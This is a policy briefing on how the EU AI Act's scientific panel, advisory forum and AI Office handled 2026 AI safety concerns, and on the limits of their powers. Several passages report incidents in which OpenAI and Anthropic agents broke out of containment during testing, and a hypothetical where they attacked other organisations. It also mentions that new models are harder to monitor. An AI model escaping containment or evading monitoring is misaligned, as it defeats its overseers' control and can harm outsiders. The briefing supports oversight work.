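The forum first met on 19 June 2026. At its second meeting, on 16 November, it adopted its rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, represents the non-commercial members, and Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese AI company, represents the commercial ones. The members then split into groups to discuss either AI companions or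 AI agents, subjects on which the AI Office may ask for their advice.

The panel discussed a current danger sooner, at a special meeting on 9 October with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. The meeting was about incidents in which companies had lost control of their models. The members also discussed whether people can still monitor what models do and the possibility that AI will improve itself.

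Virkkunen announced by 14 October that the AI Office had already sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office did so because the documents the companies had disclosed voluntarily were, in its view, insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

The panel's members contributed questions to these requests, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached its containment, including whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, a newsletter of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. The panel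 had discussed that subject on 9 October, so its members may have contributed this question too.

On 23 November the panel met in person for the first time. The AI Office reported on its enforcement work and invited the members to suggest topics. They began to plan work in five areas: evaluations; cyberattacks; manipulation and other social risks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and loss of control.

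The Commission's accounts of these meetings do not mention a qualified alert, but the members could have sent one that was not made public. The secretariat has to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, apart from confidential material, but the regulation does not explicitly require it to publish alerts. The members also may not have needed to send one, because the AI Office was already investigating.

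The Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or January, according to Bloomberg, as cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

### Do the rules cover a model that escapes during a test?

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. The Act exempts research, and both companies were testing their models when the agents broke out. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

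If the research exemption covers everything a company does before it releases a model, a panel alert about an unreleased model might lead to no action, even if agents running on that model had already attacked other organisations. The Commission has a stronger case if the company already sells the same model, because the company's duty to assess risks then clearly applies. A dangerous model can still harm outsiders when its developer calls the work research, so lawmakers should settle the scope of the exemption if the Commission or the courts do not.

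### What did the 2026 amendment change?

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on 16 June 2026, and the regulation took effect on 27 July.

The amendment postponed the duties for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The rules for hiring software, for example, are already law, but most do not apply yet. The amendment also banned more uses of AI and gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

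It left the panel and its alerts in place. In November the Commission's web page still listed Article 68 as the panel's legal basis and warnings about systemic risks as one of its main tasks. The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August despite the delay for high-risk systems, so it can now act on an alert.

### What can Parliament ask of the panel and the forum?

Parliament helped to create both bodies but cannot give either of them instructions. The AI Office can ask the panel for advice. National authorities that check AI products can too, if the AI Office finds their requests necessary and proportionate. The regulation gives Parliament no such right, and MEPs cannot order a study from the panel, as they can from STOA, or require it to send an alert. The panel's members may not take instructions from anyone.

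MEPs can read what the panel publishes, put questions to the Commission and invite people to hearings. During the negotiations on the amendment, Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic, Virkkunen and Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, to a hearing on the Mythos model, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. The committee could also invite the panel's chair. But he would have to keep companies' confidential information to himself, so MEPs might learn that the panel was worried without learning exactly why.

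Parliament's strongest power is to change the law together with the Council. It could, for example, ask for a yearly count of the alerts the AI Office has received and closed. The count would reveal no trade secrets, and MEPs could then ask the Commission why it had not acted.

### Can the panel get the evidence it needs?

The panel depends on the AI Office at almost every stage. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre run the panel's secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Commission chooses who works on each task. The AI Office can refuse to give members a company's documents if it foresees a risk to confidentiality.

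Some of these limits have good reasons behind them. A leaked file on a model's weaknesses could help criminals, and a mistaken alert could harm a company. The members can still start work on an alert themselves, use published research, and ask for public hearings with companies and other outsiders. The AI Office cannot prevent them from voting for an alert.

The regulation's rules for closing an alert are harder to justify. If the AI Office refuses a request for documents, it must give the panel its reasons and report the decision to the AI Board. It doesn't have to do either when it closes an alert, even though that decision matters more. The Commission could correct this by applying the same duties to both decisions.

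Better access for the panel would not help much if the information companies provided were unreliable. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society organisations, two MEPs and several researchers point out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, for instance on test results and computing power used.

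The AI Office is looking at one way to do this, "embedded" evaluations, in which outside specialists work inside a company for an extended period with much the same access as its employees. The three outsiders who investigated OpenAI's agents had only six days there. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a workshop on embedded evaluations in January 2027, which will also discuss what evaluators may publish and when a company may remove passages. So far this is only a discussion, and it does not require any company to admit such evaluators.

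### Does the AI Office have enough people?

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates general-purpose models had 36 staff when the new powers took effect. The panel has more members than that. By October, the Commission was facing criticism for its slow enforcement of the Act and its lack of resources, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). In a conference speech about international safety rules, Virkkunen said the EU would keep enforcing its own rules and called for national AI safety organisations to cooperate more closely.

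The panel lets the AI Office use 60 specialists without employing them full-time. They can design tests, advise on which models to examine first and carry out some evaluations. But most of them have other jobs, and each alert also makes work for the AI Office's staff. The 36 staff who handle alerts can probably decide within two weeks whether one deserves an investigation. They would find it much harder to run several investigations at once, and more than one company had incidents in the summer of 2026.
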